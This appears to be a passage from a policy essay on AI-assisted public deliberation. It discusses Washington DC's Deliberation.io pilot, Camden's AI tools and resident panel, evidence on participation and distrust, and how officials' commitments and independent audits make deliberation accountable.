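### Washington's question about AI

Washington, D.C. used a newer platform, Deliberation.io, to ask people how far the city government should support AI innovation. The platform came from research groups at MIT and Stanford, and the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer introduced it in July 2025 (*Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program*). Participants answer anonymously, read and vote on other people's comments, and respond to follow-up questions. An algorithm chooses which comments to show so that people see a range of views, not just the loudest.

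More than 100 residents also attended a listening session that combined the platform with in-person discussions. Homeowners, renters, parents and students wanted different things, but all asked for a single place to find city services without having to know which agency ran them. In slides from November 2025, the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer promised to publish the results, use them to guide spending on AI and the city's websites, involve more people and follow the city's existing principles for AI.

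The slides also say that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's websites. The wording suggests that residents supported spending the city had already planned. Such support can be useful to officials, but a change of plan would be stronger evidence that the feedback influenced them.

In independent coverage, StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported that the office was still collecting feedback after four months and had set no end date for the trial. The platform does not check where people live. The city's technology chief defended this by saying that commuters' views matter too. The lack of a residency check would be a serious weakness if the city treated the results as a vote.

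### Are people willing to take part?

Mentioning AI may discourage people from joining a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about using AI for various tasks in deliberation. Sharoff (2026) writes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, and that the effect was strongest among those already sceptical of AI.

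The participants were judging an idea rather than a system they had used. Ratings of Stanford's AI moderator suggest that people who have taken part in AI-assisted discussions are often more positive. In Camden, 71% of those who answered the question in the first phase gave Remesh four or five stars out of five, and 78% did in the third.

These findings are compatible, because people who dislike AI may never take part and so never give a rating. If so, satisfaction scores will be high even when the process loses a section of the public. This is a particular problem for a citizens' assembly, which is supposed to represent everyone. An organiser could measure the loss by randomly splitting a mailing list in two, mentioning AI in the invitation to only one half, and comparing who signs up.

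Some people also ignore AI when it is optional. Camden offered its panel a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents, and hardly anyone used it. Some said they had no time, did not find it useful, had forgotten about it or were not confident using it. Before the project, residents at two workshops had supported trying new tools but wanted the council to check the results for accuracy, help people who struggled with the technology and be open about how it used AI.

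Distrust of government may discourage participation as much as distrust of AI does. In a 2023 survey that the OECD cites, fewer than one person in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. People who expect officials to ignore the result have little reason to take part, however good the software is.

### What an institution has to add

Even a well-run process may change nothing, and better statements from an AI would not fix this. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (2026), Matt Leighninger of the National Civic League, an American organisation that promotes public participation, reviews three decades of experience. He finds that excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that nobody acts on, while more modest ones sometimes succeed for reasons unrelated to their quality.

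Processes tend to have more effect when officials commit themselves beforehand, for instance by promising to put the recommendations to a vote or to reply publicly by a certain date. This gives the group a mandate and obliges officials to respond. A council could promise to accept or reject each recommendation within 90 days and give its reasons, so that it could not ignore any of them.

The evidence for such promises comes from comparing cases and may overstate their effect, because a government is more likely to make a promise when it already expects to like the answer, and it might have acted anyway. Still, a promise to reply takes little effort and lets everyone see what happened.

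Leighninger adds that recommendations need a critical mass of residents behind them, because politicians answer to all voters, not just a panel. Timing also matters, because public pressure fades if the decision comes long after the discussion. Camden did well on participation, with more than 1,500 people taking part, but its panel finished in March 2026 and the strategy will not be ready for approval until 2027.

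One remedy is to make deliberation a regular part of government. In Oregon, panels of citizens study ballot measures and report to voters before an election. Leighninger cites research in which voters who merely knew about the panels' work changed their sense of how much influence they had over politics. Unlike a single pilot, a permanent process also lets people complain next year if officials ignored them this year. Most of the OECD's 50 cases were one-off projects.

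Accountability also requires that people can check what the AI did. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, May 2026), Weinberg argues that public bodies mostly lack the staff to choose and audit these tools. They therefore depend on the companies that sell them, and no international standard exists to help. Camden council had experienced staff, but Demos chose which tools to try without the council's involvement.

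Weinberg also says that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the remaining obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Camden's experience suggests that the tools are an obstacle too, since one platform did not suit the council's purpose and another produced analysis it could not rely on. But better staff and stricter contracts would help with both problems, because a council that can test a platform beforehand is less likely to discover its faults once residents are using it.

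One remedy is to show participants how the AI classified their comments and let them correct any mistakes. Independent testers could also check whether a summary tool keeps rare and dissenting views as reliably as human analysts do, and Weinberg would ban public use of tools that fail. After the discussion, AI could trace each recommendation through later laws and budgets, with independent auditors checking the record. Residents who proposed cheaper home care, for example, could then look up what had happened to their proposal without reading two years of committee papers.

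Courts and arbitration bodies have an advantage because the parties to a dispute can sign a binding settlement. They would still have to show that an AI mediator had helped. A high settlement rate alone would be weak evidence, since a service can achieve one by taking easy cases or pressing the weaker side to give in. They could provide better evidence by publishing how often each side rejected the AI's proposals, whether rejection carried any penalty, and how many settlements led to a claim for non-payment. The lawyers' complaints in Law360 show AI affecting real disputes, but as a private adviser to one side rather than as a court-appointed mediator.
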